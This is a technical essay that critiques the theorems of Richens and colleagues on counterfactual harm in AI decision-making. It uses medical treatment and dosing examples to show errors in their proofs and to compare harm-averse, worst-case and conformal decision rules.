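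The harm figures require the additional assumption that a patient's noise terms are the same at every dose, so that ε cancels when we compare her improvement at 19.3 mg with her improvement at zero. This matters a great deal because ε is large. Within the trial groups, the standard deviation of patients' improvement was between 18 and 29 points, far more than the 3.9 points that remain after ε cancels.

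Suppose instead that a patient's ε at one dose is independent of her ε at any other, and that its standard deviation is 23 points. The distribution of improvement at each dose, and therefore the average curve, would be the same as before. But the difference between a patient's improvement with and without the drug would have a standard deviation of about 33 points. The expected harm at 19.3 mg would be about 8.5 points instead of 0.005, so an agent with λ above about 1.2 would prescribe no aripiprazole.

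Neither assumption is very plausible. A patient's improvement presumably depends partly on lasting facts about her that would be the same at any dose, and partly on chance events that might have gone differently. But the trials put each patient in only one dose group, so they cannot show how large each part is. The data are consistent with anything from a negligible harm to a very large one.

The variation that remains after ε cancels is also a problem. In the meta-analysis by Crippa and Orsini, the random-effects model lets the curve's coefficients differ between studies, for example because the studies recruited different kinds of participants. Richens and colleagues turn these random effects into noise terms for individual outcomes, as if each patient drew her own θ₁ and θ₂. But differences between the average curves of five trials don't measure differences between patients within a trial.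 The dose model illustrates well how the objective works, but it doesn't estimate how many people aripiprazole harms.

### When a penalty on variance backfires

In the original dose model, the variance of patients' improvement rises with the dose. An agent that maximises the average improvement minus β times the variance will therefore also choose a lower dose, without any counterfactual reasoning. Richens and colleagues argue that this only works by luck, and that an outcome shift can make the same objective harmful. Their shift adds a term to the model:

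y = θ₁ × a + θ₂ × f(a) + ε + η × (10 − 0.5a),

where η is a standard normal noise term. Untreated patients now vary much more than before, and the additional variation shrinks as the dose rises, until it disappears at 20 mg. According to the paper, it is simple to check that for every positive β, the dose that the variance-averse agent chooses has a lower average effect than the dose with the best average and also does more harm.

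The first half of the claim is correct. A dose of 19.3 mg still has the best average effect, because η has a mean of zero. The variance is lowest at about 16.7 mg, so the variance-averse agent chooses a dose between 16.7 and 19.3 mg, and a larger β moves that dose closer to 16.7 mg. All these doses have a slightly lower average effect than 19.3 mg.

The second half is false for the model as written. A patient has the same η at every dose, so η contributes 10η to her improvement without the drug and (10 − 0.5a)η with it. The difference is −0.5aη, which varies more at higher doses. At 19.3 mg, the improvement due to the drug has a standard deviation of about 10.4 points, and the expected harm is 0.88 points. At 16.7 mg, these fall to about 9.0 and 0.56 points. The variance-averse agent therefore does less harm than the agent that maximises the average. Its choice is also not strictly harmful,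 because every other dose with at least as good an average effect is higher and does more harm.

The claim becomes true if we change how the noise terms are related. Suppose a single standard normal number e for each patient determines both her response to the drug and the additional variation. Her improvement is then the average for her dose, plus σ(a) × e, plus ε, where σ(a) is the combined standard deviation of the two sources of variation at dose a in the original version. The distribution of improvement at every dose stays the same. But σ(a) falls from 10 points without the drug to about 4 points at 19.3 mg, and now only the difference between these two standard deviations affects harm.

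| | 16.7 mg | 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Average improvement over no drug | 10.25 points | 10.40 points |
| Variance of improvement, leaving out ε | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| Expected harm, separate noise terms | 0.56 points | 0.88 points |
| Expected harm, single noise term | 0.14 points | 0.10 points |

With a single noise term, 19.3 mg has the better average effect and also does less harm, so a strong penalty on variance leads to a strictly harmful choice. Weaker penalties also lead to strictly harmful choices, because harm falls steadily as the dose rises from 16.7 to 19.3 mg. The general formula for harm in the paper's appendix assumes a single noise term, which may explain the claim.

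A trial would give the same results in both versions of the shifted model, however many patients took part. The variance-averse agent would also choose the same dose in both, because its score depends only on the average and variance at each dose, but that choice is strictly harmful in only one version.

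## The proof that interventional objectives fail

Richens and colleagues argue that every factual objective can fail as the variance penalty did. For any objective function J, they construct an outcome shift after which maximising the expected value of J is strictly harmful, provided the user cares enough about outcomes.

### The definitions behind the theorems

An environment, in what follows, is a causal model of how the agent's actions lead to outcomes. The theorems build on the definitions of strictly harmful actions and objectives, which are Definitions 5 and 6 of the paper. As a reminder, an action is strictly harmful if an alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, and an objective is strictly harmful if one of its optimal policies might take such an action. The theorems also use two further definitions:

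- Definition 7: an outcome shift replaces a model M with a model M′ that has a different distribution of the outcome's noise term, P′(e) ≠ P(e), or a different function for the outcome, f′(a, x, e) ≠ f(a, x, e), or both.
- Definition 8: a utility function is outcome dependent for a set of actions in context x if, for any two different actions aᵢ and aⱼ in the set, the largest value of U(aᵢ, x, y) over all outcomes y is greater than the smallest value of U(aⱼ, x, y).

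An outcome shift does not change the user's preferences, and it need not change the probability of any outcome. Going from the first model of the two treatments to the second is an outcome shift because it changes which patients die after each treatment.

Outcome dependence means that the best result of any action is better for the user than the worst result of any other action. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated does not meet this condition. Her U(treated, dies) > U(untreated, lives), so she wants the treatment whatever the survival rates are, and an agent can decide without knowing them. Richens and colleagues mention only this kind of patient, but their definition also excludes the opposite kind, such as someone who would rather die than accept a blood transfusion.

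Most patients meet the condition, including many with strong feelings about the treatment itself. Suppose a patient finds treatment 1 so unpleasant that she assigns a utility of only 0.1 to surviving with it, compared with 1 for surviving without it and 0 for dying. Her utility is still outcome dependent, because she prefers surviving with treatment 1 to dying.

### What the two theorems claim

Theorem 3 is about agents that maximise the user's own expected utility. Suppose in some context her utility U is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action. Then there is an outcome shift from M to M′ such that U is a strictly harmful objective in M′.

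Theorem 4 applies to all factual objectives. Suppose that in some context the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions. Then for every function J(a, x, y) there is an outcome shift from M to M′ such that J is a strictly harmful objective in M′.

Theorem 4 shows that for every objective J, there is some shift after which J is unsafe. The shift may depend on J, and the theorem does not imply that any single environment makes every objective unsafe or that most shifts are dangerous. Retraining does not help, because the theorem is about policies that are already optimal for J in the new environment.

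Richens and colleagues prove both theorems by constructing the environments. The proof of Theorem 4 has four steps.

### Step 1: make the potential outcomes independent

Imagine that each patient carries a sealed envelope for every action, containing the outcome she would have under that action. We fill each envelope by a separate random draw, using whatever probabilities we like. When the agent acts, the patient opens the envelope for that action.

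This is a structural causal model. The noise term E is the whole set of envelopes, and the function for the outcome reads the right one, so that f(a, x, E) = E(a, x). Because the draws are separate, the potential outcomes are independent:

P(Y_a = y, Y_a′ = y′ | x) = P(Y_a = y | x) × P(Y_a′ = y′ | x), for any two different actions a and a′.

We chose the probabilities freely, so a model of this kind exists for any set of interventional distributions. This is the paper's Lemma 1.

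For the two treatments, the envelope for no treatment contains survival with probability 0.5, and each treatment's envelope contains survival with probability 0.8. Each treatment therefore has a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

To cover users with other preferences, the general proof allows each action only two possible outcomes, the best and the worst for the user under that action. Here 1 and 0 stand for these outcomes instead of survival and death.

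### Step 2: change the harm without changing the trial results

Now take the model with independent outcomes and let φ be a small number, positive or negative. We move some patients between the four groups as follows:

| How the patient responds to treatment 1 | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Lives with or without it | 0.4 + φ |
| Lives only with it | 0.4 − φ |
| Lives only without it | 0.1 − φ |
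| Dies either way | 0.1 + φ |

The survival rates stay at 80% with treatment 1 and 50% without it, but the harm of treatment 1 is now 0.1 − φ, where φ can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Nothing changes for treatment 2.

At φ = 0.1, the four shares are 50%, 30%, 0% and 20%, as in the first model of the treatments. If we make the same change for treatment 2 instead of treatment 1, we get the second model, in which the treatments' roles are swapped.

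| Environment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First model (φ = 0.1 for treatment 1) | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second model (φ = 0.1 for treatment 2) | 0.1 | 0 |
| φ = −0.1 for treatment 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All four environments have survival rates of 50%, 80% and 80%.

Lemma 2 of the paper generalises this to other utility functions. Let D(i, j) be the amount by which the user would have been better off if the default action had led to outcome i and action a to outcome j, or zero if she would not have been better off. Moving probability by φ then changes the expected harm of a by

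φ × [D(0, 0) + D(1, 1) − D(1, 0) − D(0, 1)].

If the user cares only about survival, D(1, 0) is 1 and the other terms are 0, so the bracket equals −1 and a positive φ reduces the harm, as in the table. Richens and colleagues conclude that the bracket is positive, although the inequality they derive just before implies that it is negative. Correcting this error only swaps the labels of their two environments, because the proof requires harm to go up in one and down in the other, in either order. With three or more actions, their formula for moving probability also needs a factor for the outcomes of the remaining actions, since otherwise some shares could become negative.

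Definition 8 also allows the bracket to be zero, which is a more serious problem. Suppose an assistant can bet $10 of Alice's money on either of two horses at even odds, and the default is not to bet. If she has no bet, she does not care who wins. Her utility is outcome dependent for all three actions, because winning a bet is better than not betting, and not betting is better than losing. But the harm of a bet is $10 times the probability of losing it, which an interventional distribution determines.

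In this case the designers can choose a J that counts every dollar lost 1 + λ times. The expected value of J then equals the expected harm-penalised utility in every environment, so J is never strictly harmful, and Theorem 4 is false as stated. The theorem needs the further assumption that the user's utility also depends on the outcome when the agent takes the default action. This assumption usually holds in medicine, since an untreated patient still cares whether she lives.

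In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) explain more generally when trial data are enough. They let the loss depend on all of a person's potential outcomes at once, and they assume that, among people with the same measured characteristics, treatment choice is unrelated to those outcomes. Under this assumption, the data determine the expected loss if and only if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome.

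Harm does not have this form. In the treatment example, the harm of treatment 1 is the average of Y₀ × (1 − Y₁), or Y₀ − Y₀Y₁. The average of Y₀ is the survival rate without treatment, but the average of the product Y₀Y₁ is the share of patients who would live either way, and no trial shows how large that group is.

### Step 3: reverse the order of harm

The next step of the proof requires two actions that are equally good for the user on average. Outcome dependence guarantees that such a case exists, because the possible utilities of these two actions and the default action overlap. One can therefore choose outcome probabilities that give all three actions the same expected utility.

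If the other two actions also do equal harm, moving probability in one direction makes the first more harmful than the second, and moving it in the other direction makes the first less harmful. This gives two environments, such as the two models of the treatments, with the same interventional distributions but opposite orders of harm.

If the harms are unequal, Richens and colleagues equalize them by mixing the more harmful action with the default. Suppose one action has an expected harm of 0.2 and the other 0.1. An agent that tosses a fair coin, taking the more harmful action on heads and the default on tails, has an expected harm of 0.1, because the default does no harm compared with itself. Its expected utility stays the same, since all three actions have the same expected utility. The proof then compares this coin toss with the less harmful action and excludes the default as a separate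 option. This restriction matters because the agent could otherwise avoid harm by taking the default.

### Step 4: the objective is wrong in one of the environments

The agent's score for an action is the expected value of J. The outcome probabilities and J are the same in both environments, so the scores are too. If one of the two treatments has the higher score, the agent gives it in both environments, and in one of them that choice is strictly harmful.

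If the scores are equal, every choice between the treatments is optimal, so at least one optimal policy is strictly harmful in each model. A fixed tie-breaking rule does not help, because an agent that always gives treatment 1 when the scores are equal will be right in the first model but wrong in the second.

### Why a penalty chosen in advance fails

Designers who know that treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived could try to make J account for this. Richens and colleagues consider penalizing deaths after treatment 2 more than deaths after treatment 1, so that J(2, dies) < J(1, dies).

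This works in the first model. Suppose J is 1 if the patient lives, 0 if she dies after treatment 1, and −0.5 if she dies after treatment 2. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. These scores equal the expected harm-penalised utilities for λ = 1, because half of the patients who die after treatment 2 in this model would have lived without it. The agent therefore gives treatment 1 and does no harm.

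After a shift to the second model, the scores are still 0.8 and 0.7, so the agent still gives treatment 1. But the correct harm-penalised utilities are now 0.7 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment 2. The penalty encoded a fact about which deaths the treatments caused, and that fact is no longer true.

The mistake can also lower the survival rate. Suppose that only 30% of patients in the second model are resistant to treatment 2, instead of 40%. Treatment 2 then has a survival rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%, and it still harms nobody. Its score rises to 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.775, which is still below treatment 1's score of 0.8, so the agent continues to give treatment 1. Fewer patients survive than would with treatment 2, and 10% of patients die when they would have lived without treatment.

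Human feedback could introduce the same kind of penalty without anyone writing it down. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages Alice's treatments, tests and lifestyle. Its reward includes feedback from Alice and from clinicians, who penalise actions that seem harmful compared with standard treatment rules. The assistant may look safe when first deployed. But if its reward is a fixed function of actions, context and health outcomes, that reward is still a J, and some outcome shift will make it strictly harmful. Clinicians who found out about the shift could give different feedback, but the assistant would then have a different J.

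### Rules that are not the expected value of any J

Theorem 4 is about expected values of functions J(a, x, y), but the last step of the proof uses only the fact that the scores are the same in both environments. Any rule that calculates its scores from interventional distributions has this property, so the argument applies to all interventional objectives, whether or not they take an average.

For example, the variance of survival is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for each treatment in both models, so an agent that maximises average survival minus β times the variance is indifferent between the treatments. Some policy that is optimal under this objective is therefore strictly harmful.

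A worst-case rule, which chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad, also gives the two treatments equal scores, because patients can die after either. Comparing the average outcome among the worst-off 10% of patients, or the probability of falling below some threshold, would also fail, because these quantities depend only on the distribution of outcomes under each treatment.

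Some interventional rules account for what other actions would have achieved. Koch and Imai describe a judge who must release an arrested person, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. The judge might assign a loss to detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. The expected loss depends on the share of people who would commit no crime if released, so the judge can calculate it from the interventional distribution of outcomes under release.

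The score for detention then depends on what happens under release, which a fixed J(a, x, y) does not allow. Koch and Imai show that, with three or more options, such losses can rank decision rules in ways that no loss based only on the actual outcome can reproduce. Interventional objectives are thus a larger class than the factual objectives in Theorem 4, but they still cannot distinguish the two models of the treatments.

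Koch and Imai's judge might also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. This penalty depends on the joint distribution of potential outcomes, because it concerns what the same person would do under release and under supervision. Trial data therefore don't determine its expected value.

The argument even applies to a rule that Richens and colleagues recommend. If the agent does not know the causal model, they suggest replacing the harm in its objective with the largest harm consistent with the data. This limit depends only on interventional distributions. It is 0.2 for both treatments, so both score 0.8 − 0.2λ, and the agent may give treatment 2 in the first model, where that is strictly harmful. The rule does offer some protection, because the true harm cannot exceed the limit. If an agent following the rule prefers a treatment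 to the default, that treatment's benefit is at least 1 + λ times its harm. But the agent cannot find out which of two treatments with the same survival rate is less harmful.

### Why Theorem 3 is weaker than it looks

To prove Theorem 3, one chooses outcome probabilities that give the default and the other action the same expected utility, and makes their potential outcomes independent. The other action then does some harm and the default does none, so the other action is strictly harmful. But an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the two, so one of its optimal policies takes the harmful action.

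An action that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only if it ties exactly with a less harmful alternative. By Definition 5, a strictly harmful action a has an alternative with less harm and at least as much expected utility. If a maximises expected utility, the alternative can't have more, so the two must be equal.

A tiny change in the survival rates breaks the tie. If treatment 2 saves 80.1% of patients instead of 80%, giving it is no longer strictly harmful, even if it still kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it. If it saves 79.9%, the agent gives treatment 1. If the agent in Theorem 3 can choose only between the default and one other action, it can also avoid ever taking a strictly harmful action by taking the default whenever the two tie.

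Kallus proves a related result about policies that give each group of patients whichever of two treatments has the better average outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, the data are always consistent with such a policy harming nobody compared with giving each group the other treatment, and usually also consistent with it harming some people. So even a large trial may not show whether an agent that maximises survival harms anyone.

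Theorem 4 is less fragile for other objectives. If an objective gives one treatment a higher score when both have the same survival rate, we can improve the other treatment slightly without changing the agent's choice. The agent then chooses the treatment with the lower survival rate, even in the environment where that treatment is also the more harmful one. The penalty on deaths after treatment 2 failed in this way when the survival rates were 80% and 85%.

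When the objective is the user's own expected utility, though, Theorem 4 still depends on exact ties. It shows only that no fixed way of choosing between two tied treatments is right in every environment. This leaves a gap in the case against maximising expected utility, because the intuitive objection doesn't depend on a tie. Someone who objects to treatment 2 at a survival rate of 80% would presumably still object to it at 80.1%.

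### A version without ties

This objection requires a particular degree of harm aversion. Suppose that we fix λ and ask whether an interventional rule can always make the same choice as an agent that maximises expected harm-penalised utility. For two actions a₁ and a₂, the difference between their expected harm-penalised utilities is

E[V | a₂, x] − E[V | a₁, x] = (E[U | a₂, x] − E[U | a₁, x]) − λ × (E[h | a₂, x] − E[h | a₁, x]).

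The difference in expected utility between actions a₁ and a₂ is the same in any two environments with the same interventional distributions, but the difference in harm can vary. Suppose a₂ has the higher expected utility, by u, and does d more harm than a₁ in the first environment and d less in the second. If λ × d > u, the harm-averse agent chooses a₁ in the first environment and a₂ in the second. An interventional rule makes the same choice in both, so it disagrees with the harm-averse agent in one of them.

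Suppose, for example, that treatment 2 now saves 82% of patients and treatment 1 still saves 80%. In environment A, treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived untreated and treatment 1 harms nobody. In environment B it is the other way round. Here u is 0.02 and d is 0.1, so the two environments call for different choices whenever λ is above 0.2. For λ = 1, the expected harm-penalised utilities are:

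| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Environment B | 0.70 | 0.82 |

An agent that maximises survival gives treatment 2 in both environments and loses 0.08 in A. An agent that gives treatment 1 in both loses 0.12 in B. A rule that chooses between the treatments at random loses something in both environments. If it gives treatment 1 to 40% of patients and treatment 2 to the rest, it loses 0.048 in each, and no other interventional rule has a smaller worst-case loss.

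This version does not rely on the notion of a strictly harmful action, but it assumes that harm-penalised utility is the right standard. In environment A, treatment 2 leads to the most survivors. Giving it is a mistake only for someone willing to give up two survivors in every hundred patients to avoid killing ten who would have lived untreated.

It also shows where interventional rules are good enough. Suppose the agent must give one of the two treatments, treatment 1 saves 80% of patients, and untreated patients have a 50% chance of surviving. If treatment 2 saves a share s of patients, where s is at least 0.5, its harm is between 0 and 1 − s. For λ = 1, treatment 2 is better in every possible environment if s is above 0.9, because it scores at least s − (1 − s), which is more than 0.8, and treatment 1 scores at most 0.8. If s is below 0.6, treatment 1 is always better, because it scores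 at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and treatment 2 scores at most s.

Between 60% and 90%, the right choice depends on facts that can't be worked out from the survival rates. For λ = 0.1, this range narrows to 78% to about 82%. An agent that is only slightly averse to harm can therefore rely on survival rates for most decisions, but a strongly averse agent often can't.

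## Avoiding harm by refusing to help

An agent without a causal model can avoid every strictly harmful action by always taking the default action. Its designers only have to set J(a, x, y) to 1 for the default action and 0 for every other action. In the treatment example, an agent with this objective would never treat anyone.

The default has zero expected harm in every environment. No alternative can do less harm, so the default is never a strictly harmful action, and this J is never a strictly harmful objective under any outcome shift.

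Theorem 4 covers every J, including the always-default objective, so it is false as stated. The horse bets were already a counterexample, but they required a user who doesn't care about the outcome unless she has bet on it. The always-default objective is a counterexample for any user, including a patient who wants to live whether or not she receives treatment.

### How the proof excludes the default

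Richens and colleagues limit the agent's options only in the proof of Theorem 4, where, in the step for unequal harms, they "restrict the agent to choose" between the less harmful action and the mixture. The theorem's statement mentions the default and two other actions but does not limit which of them the agent may take.

They mention no restriction for the case where the harms are equal, but the argument still needs one. They infer that J must give the higher score to whichever action becomes less harmful. This follows only if the agent takes one of the two actions. If J scores the default above both, the agent takes neither, and how J ranks them doesn't matter. The supplement to the NeurIPS paper repeats the theorem directly above this proof, again without the restriction.

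With the restriction added, the theorem applies to an agent that has to do something other than the default. Some decisions are like this. For example, if the default is a standard drug and the hospital has run out, the doctor has to choose among the other drugs. But in the paper's main examples, the agent could leave the patient untreated or leave Alice's investment alone.

### What happens if the default stays available

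Richens and colleagues do not work out this case, but the derivation below uses the same kind of paired models as their paper.

Suppose that a patient cares only about surviving. Her chance of surviving is p₀ without treatment and p with either of two treatments, where 0 < p₀ ≤ p < 1. The expected values of J for no treatment and for treatment 1 are

S₀ = p₀ × J(0, lives) + (1 − p₀) × J(0, dies),

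S₁ = p × J(1, lives) + (1 − p) × J(1, dies),

and S₂ has the same form as S₁. Call J safe if no outcome shift makes it strictly harmful.

Suppose S₁ is the highest of the three scores or ties for the highest. Then at least one optimal policy gives treatment 1. The survival rates allow each treatment to have any harm from 0 to the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p, and the harm of one treatment does not constrain the harm of the other. So in some model with these survival rates, treatment 1 harms some patients and treatment 2 harms nobody. Treatment 1 is strictly harmful in that model, so J is not safe. The same argument applies to treatment 2. A safe J must therefore score withholding treatment higher than giving either treatment.

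Suppose that J is 1 if the patient lives and 0 if she dies, plus a bonus b if the agent does not treat her. If the survival rate is 50% without treatment and 80% with it, the bonus must exceed 0.3 for the agent to refuse to treat her. But a bonus of 0.31 is not enough if the rates shift to 10% and 90%. No treatment then scores 0.41 and each treatment scores 0.9, so the agent treats patients again and may choose the more harmful treatment. The bonus must exceed p − p₀ for every possible pair of survival rates, so it must be at least 1. The agent then scores at least as much when an untreated patient dies as when a treated patient lives.

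This is true of every safe J, not only of those with a bonus. Let p approach 1 and p₀ approach 0. Then S₀ approaches J(0, dies) and S₁ approaches J(1, lives). Since S₀ is greater than S₁ all the way, it follows in the limit that

J(0, dies) ≥ J(1, lives),

and likewise for treatment 2. A safe J must rate an untreated death at least as highly as a treated recovery.

The agent also refuses to treat when the two treatments are not equally good. S₁ depends on the survival rate of treatment 1 but not on that of treatment 2, so if S₀ is greater than S₁ when both treatments save 99% of patients, S₀ is still greater when treatment 2 saves only 60%. An agent with a safe J will therefore withhold a treatment that would raise a patient's chance of surviving from 1% to 99%. Even when a treatment is certain to work, the agent is at best indifferent about giving it.

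Designers could arrive at such an objective by accident. Suppose a hospital scores its agent only on deaths among the patients the agent treats, so that J is −1 if a treated patient dies and 0 otherwise. Withholding treatment always scores 0, while a treatment with survival rate p has an expected score of −(1 − p). This J is safe, but the agent treats nobody unless the treatment never fails.

So if the default stays available and designers use the expected value of a J, either some outcome shift makes J strictly harmful or J never gives the agent a reason to treat anyone. Designers can't avoid this by considering only realistic survival rates, because for J to be safe at rates of 50% and 80%, the agent must refuse both treatments at those rates.

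### Why it takes two treatments

If only one treatment is available, a bonus of 0.01 for not treating is enough to avoid the dilemma. The agent then gives the treatment only if it raises the survival rate by at least one percentage point. In that case no alternative is as good for the patient on average, so the treatment cannot be strictly harmful. The dilemma arises when two treatments are equally effective and the agent cannot tell from the survival rates which one does more harm.

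An agent that maximises expected harm-penalised utility does not face the dilemma either, because its score depends on the causal model. The agent gives whichever treatment harms nobody, however large λ is, so being extremely averse to harm is not the same as refusing to treat anyone.

*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) uses the trolley problem to introduce a similar contrast. A trolley's brakes have failed, and the driver can either stay on course and kill five people or turn onto a side track and kill one. Suppose the default is to stay on course, and we add up harm and benefit over everyone involved. A harm-averse agent turns if the benefit of 5 is more than (1 + λ) times the harm of 1, which is true when λ is below 4. If the side track were empty, it would turn at any λ, but an agent that always takes the default would still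 stay on course.

### A rule that avoids the dilemma

The derivation is about expected values of a function J and does not extend to every interventional rule. One counterexample is an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility, or the default if several actions tie for the highest. It never takes a strictly harmful action, because maximising expected utility can lead to one only when there is a tie, and in a tie this agent takes the default, which does no harm.

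This agent does treat patients. If treatment 1 saves 80% of them and treatment 2 saves 79.9%, it gives treatment 1. If both save 80%, it gives neither. No J can produce this behaviour as its only optimal policy. S₁ would have to be greater than S₀ in the first case and smaller in the second, but both scores stay the same, because the only difference between the cases is that treatment 2 is slightly better in the second.

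Few people would want a hospital to use this agent, because it would give either treatment if that were the only one available, but gives neither when both are available and equally good. This leaves patients with a 50% chance of surviving. For an agent with λ = 1, withholding treatment is a mistake in every possible model. The harm of a treatment is at most 0.2, so each treatment has an expected harm-penalised utility of at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 for no treatment.

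The rule also ignores harm whenever there is no tie. In the earlier example where treatment 2 saves 82% of patients and treatment 1 saves 80%, an agent following the rule gives treatment 2 in both environments, just like an agent that maximises survival.

### Penalising the largest possible harm

A more sensible way to be cautious is to subtract λ times the largest harm consistent with the data, as Richens and colleagues suggest for agents that do not know the causal model.

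The largest possible harm is the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p, which is 0.2 for both treatments. Richens and colleagues give this limit correctly, but when they convert it into a limit on the harm to a patient who has died after treatment, they divide the death rate with treatment by the survival rate without it. They should divide that survival rate by the death rate.

For treatment 2, the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 on the harm to a patient who dies. But in the first model that harm is 0.5, so the formula is wrong. The correct ratio is 0.5 / 0.2, which is more than 1, so the limit is 1. Multiplying this limit by the 20% death rate gives an expected harm of at most 0.2, which matches what we already know.

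With the correct limit, each treatment scores 0.8 − 0.2λ and no treatment scores 0.5. The agent therefore refuses both treatments if λ is above 1.5. In the first model, it then refuses treatment 1, which harms nobody and would save 30 more patients in every hundred than no treatment.

When λ is below 1.5, the agent treats patients but is still indifferent between the treatments, because the limit is an interventional quantity. Raising λ only makes the agent stop treating patients, and never makes it choose the harmless treatment over the harmful one.

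How much this caution costs depends on the survival rates:

| Survival rate without treatment | Survival rate with treatment | Largest possible harm | The agent refuses if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.05 | 9 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.05 | 15 |

The rule works well if few patients die after treatment, or if few would have lived without it, because the treatment then cannot kill many people who would otherwise have lived. It works badly for a moderately helpful treatment for a disease that many people survive without treatment.

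The rule is even more restrictive for aripiprazole. Suppose, as before, that individual patients' improvement has a standard deviation of about 23 points at every dose. In the worst case consistent with the trials, the patients who would improve most without the drug improve least with it. The difference between a patient's improvement with and without the drug then has a standard deviation of about 46 points, and the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 14 points.

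The average improvement due to the drug is only 10.4 points, so the agent prescribes no aripiprazole if λ is above about 0.76. Richens and colleagues set out to improve the drug's dose in this example, and they use values of 10 and 100 for λ. An agent that followed their advice for an unknown causal model would refuse to prescribe the drug at either value.

### Putting a cap on harm

Designers could limit harm instead of penalising it. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) looks for policies whose harm rate, the probability that a patient does worse than she would have done untreated, is at most a chosen level α. The paper points out that treating each patient with probability α trivially meets this requirement, because a policy cannot harm people it does not treat.

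With α = 5%, this policy treats a random 5% of patients. If they receive either of the two treatments, the overall survival rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 51.5%. Designers who know that a treatment harms at most 20% of patients can treat 25% and still be sure of meeting the limit, which raises the survival rate to 57.5%. Giving treatment 1 to everyone would save 80% and, in the first model, harm nobody. But the designers cannot be sure from survival rates alone that the first model is true.

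The paper calls the random policy clearly suboptimal. Its own method is meant to identify the patients whom the treatment could harm and withhold treatment from them, rather than at random.

### Choosing which mistake to guard against

An agent that penalises the largest possible harm guards against wrongly treating someone, but does not guard in the same way against wrongly refusing to treat them. Ben-Michael and colleagues make the choice of which mistake to guard against explicit by asking which policy the agent should be compared with.

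They consider a binary outcome such as survival and assign a gain to treating a patient who lives only with the treatment, and a loss to treating a patient who lives only without it. They also allow for a cost of treatment. If the gain is 1, the loss is 1 + λ and the cost is zero, their framework gives the same ranking of treatment and no treatment as harm-penalised utility. When the survival rates are 50% and 80% and the treatment harms a share h of patients, treating everyone instead of nobody changes the average score by

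(0.3 + h) × 1 − h × (1 + λ) = 0.3 − λh,

where h is between 0 and 0.2. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some other policy. That other policy may be to treat nobody, to treat everybody, or to follow an oracle that knows what a trial cannot reveal. Applied to a single treatment and patients whom the agent cannot tell apart, these comparisons give the following results:

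| Comparison policy | Largest loss from treating | Largest loss from not treating | The agent treats if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.2λ − 0.3 | 0 | λ is below 1.5 |
| Treat everybody | 0 | 0.3 | always |
| Oracle | 0.2λ − 0.3, or 0 if that is negative | 0.3 | λ is below 3 |

Comparing with a policy of treating nobody gives the same threshold as penalising the largest possible harm. Comparing with a policy of treating everybody leads the agent to treat at any λ, because the treatment may harm nobody, and the agent would then lose 0.3 by withholding it. The oracle comparison takes both mistakes into account. At λ = 2, the agent could lose 0.1 by treating and 0.3 by not treating, so it treats. At λ = 4, it could lose 0.5 by treating, so it doesn't.

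All three agents have the same data and the same λ, so they agree on how bad it is to harm a patient. They disagree at λ = 2 only because their designers chose different policies for comparison. Someone who wants an agent to "first, do no harm" might compare its policy with treating nobody, but they would have to defend this choice separately from the choice of λ.

Treating everyone might kill up to 20% of patients, who would have lived without the treatment. Treating no one would fail to save at least 30% of patients, and possibly as many as 50%, because the share who live only with the treatment is 0.3 + h.

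Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in data on right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. They used clinical variables to learn rules for which patients should undergo it, and varied how much more weight they gave to causing a death than to failing to prevent one. The rules differed substantially depending on this weighting and on the comparison policy. Rules that limited the worst-case share of patients harmed increased the worst-case share they failed to save.

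## Whether an agent could know how much harm it causes

The two models of the treatments are also a problem for the objective that Richens and colleagues propose. Both models give the same survival rates, but the treatment that is more harmful in one is less harmful in the other. An agent that learns only from trials cannot find out which model is true, so it cannot reliably choose the harmless treatment, whatever its objective.

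### The proof applied to a harm-averse agent

A learning agent can be treated as a rule that turns trial results into a choice of treatment. Any given set of trial results is equally likely under both models, so the agent chooses each treatment with the same probability in both. Suppose it gives treatment 1 with probability q and treatment 2 otherwise. Its expected harm is 0.1 × (1 − q) in the first model and 0.1 × q in the second. For any q, the expected harm is at least 0.05 in one of the models, whether the agent has λ = 100 or ignores harm. The agent could avoid the harm by treating nobody, but then 30 more patients in every hundred would die.

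Giving the agent an initial guess about which model is true does not help much. Suppose the agent assigns probability w to the second model. It then expects a harm of 0.1 × w from treatment 1 and 0.1 × (1 − w) from treatment 2, so it gives treatment 1 if w is below one half. But no trial result will change w, because the two models predict every result equally well, so the agent's choice still depends on its initial guess however many patients are in the trial.

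Theorem 2 does not contradict this, because it assumes that the agent calculates harm from the true causal model, even after a shift from M to M′. Theorem 4 makes a less favorable assumption about an agent with a factual objective, which can retrain on outcomes from M′ but has to keep the old J.

This comparison is uneven. If the designers also knew M′, they could use it to calculate the harm h(a, x, y) and set J(a, x, y) to U(a, x, y) − λ × h(a, x, y). Once the model is fixed, J is an ordinary function of the action, context and outcome. An agent that maximised the expected value of J would make the same choices as the harm-averse agent.

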